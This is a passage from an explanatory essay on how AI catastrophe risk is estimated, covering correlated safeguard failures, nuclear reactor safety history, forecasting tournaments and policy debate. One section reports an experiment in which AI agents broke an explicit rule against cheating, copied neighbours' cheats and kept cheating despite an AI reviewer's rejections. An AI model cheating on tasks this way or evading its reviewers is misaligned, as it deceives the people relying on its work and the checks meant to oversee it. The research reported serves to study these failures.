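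The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The reductions were partly due to overconfidence. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the team's ranges for attacks without AI, which cut off the rare, very expensive cases and lowered the average. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts judged, the increases implied by the human experts' figures were sometimes more than ten times as large.

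The models also don't treat extreme losses separately, and they leave out how defenders might respond. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the estimates so that experts could see which step they disagreed about, which is a reasonable use for an unvalidated model.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, such as training AI systems to behave well, monitoring them and restricting what they can do, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the safeguards always fail at the same time, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard.

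Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the risk. Suppose a condition that defeats all ten safeguards has a 1 percent chance of occurring, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently. The chance of total failure is then about 1 percent, or 100 million times what it would be if all failures were independent. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which such methods might fail, such as developers being unwilling to make sacrifices for safety or AI abilities jumping suddenly. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't provide a correlation that modelers can use. It suggests that developers should value a safeguard for being different as well as for being reliable. If one safeguard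 fails 10 percent of the time, adding a second that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first has failed, lowers the risk to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 3 percent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that measured how failures can spread among AI agents. The experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same AI model. Each agent worked on a programming problem and could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network was set up to break an explicit rule against cheating. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

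Suppose a system goes wrong only if two particular agents both cheat. If each cheated independently 2 percent of the time, both would cheat in one case in 2,500. But if the second cheats 44 percent of the time when the first does, both would cheat in about one case in 114. The agents in the networks were workers, not safeguards, but a company that uses copies of one model to check each other could face the same problem.

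In a separate experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, 59 still went on to cheat. A reviewer that catches 99 percent of violations may therefore prevent fewer than its record suggests. But no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In smaller tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, which gives some support to using different models as checks on each other.

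### When the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for dropping that assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate of the risk. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

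A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2 percent of doses were wrong, even though lives depended on calculating them correctly.

One of their examples was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a physics experiment in New York. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

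The argument was flawed because it relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, and if they had, nobody would be alive to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

The formula matters less for estimates like Carlsmith's 5 percent than for estimates like one in a billion. Almost any error in a one-in-a-billion estimate means the true risk is higher, while an error in a 5 percent estimate could go either way. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly flawed. If the risk in that case is 1 percent, the overall estimate falls to 3.8 percent, and if it is 20 percent, the estimate rises to 9.5 percent. The correction is modest, but it depends on the probability of a catastrophe that the argument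 failed to describe, which is the hardest number to estimate.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced these problems half a century ago. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of two methods that AI risk modelers now borrow. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that path leads to an accident once in 100,000 years. The Reactor Safety Study added up all the paths and concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

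Multiplying the failure rates of backup systems is valid only if the same event cannot disable several of them. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that burned through cables controlling several safety systems, including emergency cooling.

To allow for common causes, the study took the geometric mean of two extremes for some combinations of failures. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000 if they are independent and one time in 100 if they always fail together, so the study would use one in 1,000. This was better than assuming independence, but the midpoint was a convenience and was not based on evidence about pumps.

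In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but concluded that its error ranges were greatly understated, partly because of sparse data and poor statistics. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

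The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, one core would be expected to melt in that time, but five have melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the rate were right and meltdowns were independent, the probability of five or more would be 0.4 percent. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and counting three accidents instead of five cores raises the probability to 8 percent. This test is rough because the study covered two American reactor designs, and Chernobyl's was very different.

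Jackson and colleagues note that nuclear engineers can at least list most of the ways a plant might fail. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, and AI modelers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's 20,000 reactor-years of operating experience.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts at every stage.

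Because the organizers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-term questions, they awarded prizes for accuracy on questions with answers due within a few years, for persuasive explanations, and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The table gives the median final forecasts for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
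| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates. Martin and colleagues note that the groups agreed on many predictions about AI's abilities, so the superforecasters seem to have doubted the arguments for catastrophe. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, suggested that most changes of mind in the tournament may have been "the blind leading the blind".

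The institute later recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics for a longer debate. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Both medians had changed little since the start.

When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students, in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Because a general surge in AI would affect all four measures, the results are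 closer to one failed forecast than to four.

Participants with better short-term forecasts did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the more worried group was not necessarily right about the danger too. Faster progress also bears directly on only part of the argument. If Carlsmith had been certain that developers could build advanced AI by 2070, his estimate would have risen from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. The rest of the argument depends on whether people can control such systems, which mathematics contests don't measure.

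Many published estimates also refer to different events. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity would permanently lose power by 2070, which people might survive. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a similar problem in European law, where the risk of an AI product depends on whether it is the chance of harm in one conversation or in a year of conversations. If the chance is one in a billion per conversation and people have a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one harm that year is 63 percent.

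### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They wrote that a probability can come from past cases, a theory or personal judgment. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, but there are no past cases of anything resembling extinction by AI. Physics helps astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will affect society. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not think that putting a number on a guess made it more trustworthy.

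They also denied that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging very rare events. The usual scoring rules support this view. One common rule penalizes a forecaster, on average, by the square of the error in the probability. The penalty for saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent is 0.01 points. The penalty for saying 1 percent when the true chance is one in 10,000 is about 0.0001 points, although the forecast is 100 times too high. A forecaster could make the second mistake constantly and still rank among the best.

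Their last objection was political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number that reasonable people can reject is not such a reason. They preferred policies that would be worthwhile under a wide range of estimates.

Defenders of these estimates reply that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to estimate the probability. Carlsmith wrote that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

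Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If only money matters, the rule is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never estimated it.

The same example shows when Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works. Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity differed almost sixfold, but both were well above the 0.2 percent threshold, so both groups should accept the rule. If the rule cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the choice would depend on which group's guess the government believed. The assumption that the rule halves the risk is also a guess. If the $10 billion rule reduced the risk by only a hundredth, its threshold would be 10 percent too.

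Every policy implies some judgment of the risk, as the defenders say, but a published percentage does not necessarily improve that judgment, especially if officials treat 5 percent as a measurement. Rankings of safety measures may be more useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which measure would reduce it most. They recommend comparing several models with different structures, because their disagreements show which assumptions matter.

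### Scenarios and underwriting

Other researchers want to start by describing possible disasters, because a list of known dangers may leave out the one that matters. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters and a team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then repeat the process with new or revised stories. Keeping the teams separate matters because people who have invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its probability.

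The proposal builds on an existing exercise. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a program to share the cost of terrorism insurance with private companies. The program sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack, including the date, street corner and wind direction, and asks how much they would have to pay. One recent scenario was a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover.

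In the mathematical model of Carpenter and colleagues, every possible disaster is unimagined, imagined or already observed. An analyst who relies only on history counts the observed disasters and treats the rest as impossible. Each round of storytelling moves some disasters from unimagined to imagined, so under the model's assumptions the estimates become more complete. Storytelling could also lower some fears, since a story may look much less likely once someone has to work out every step.

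The terrorism exercise is a better precedent for estimating damage than probability, because it has insurers assume that the attack has happened. For AI, the underwriters would also have to estimate the probabilities, with no more data than Carlsmith had.

A different group of methods doesn't use probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that chains of steps assume a clear triggering event, while people might lose control of AI gradually, without any single part failing. One alternative, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, maps who is supposed to control what and looks for ways their instructions could become unsafe. Another, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks at how small variations in everyday work could combine into a dangerous situation. A developer could use either method to find and fix a weakness that several safeguards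 share without first estimating how likely a catastrophe is, but neither is enough for a government to judge whether a $500 billion rule is worth its cost.
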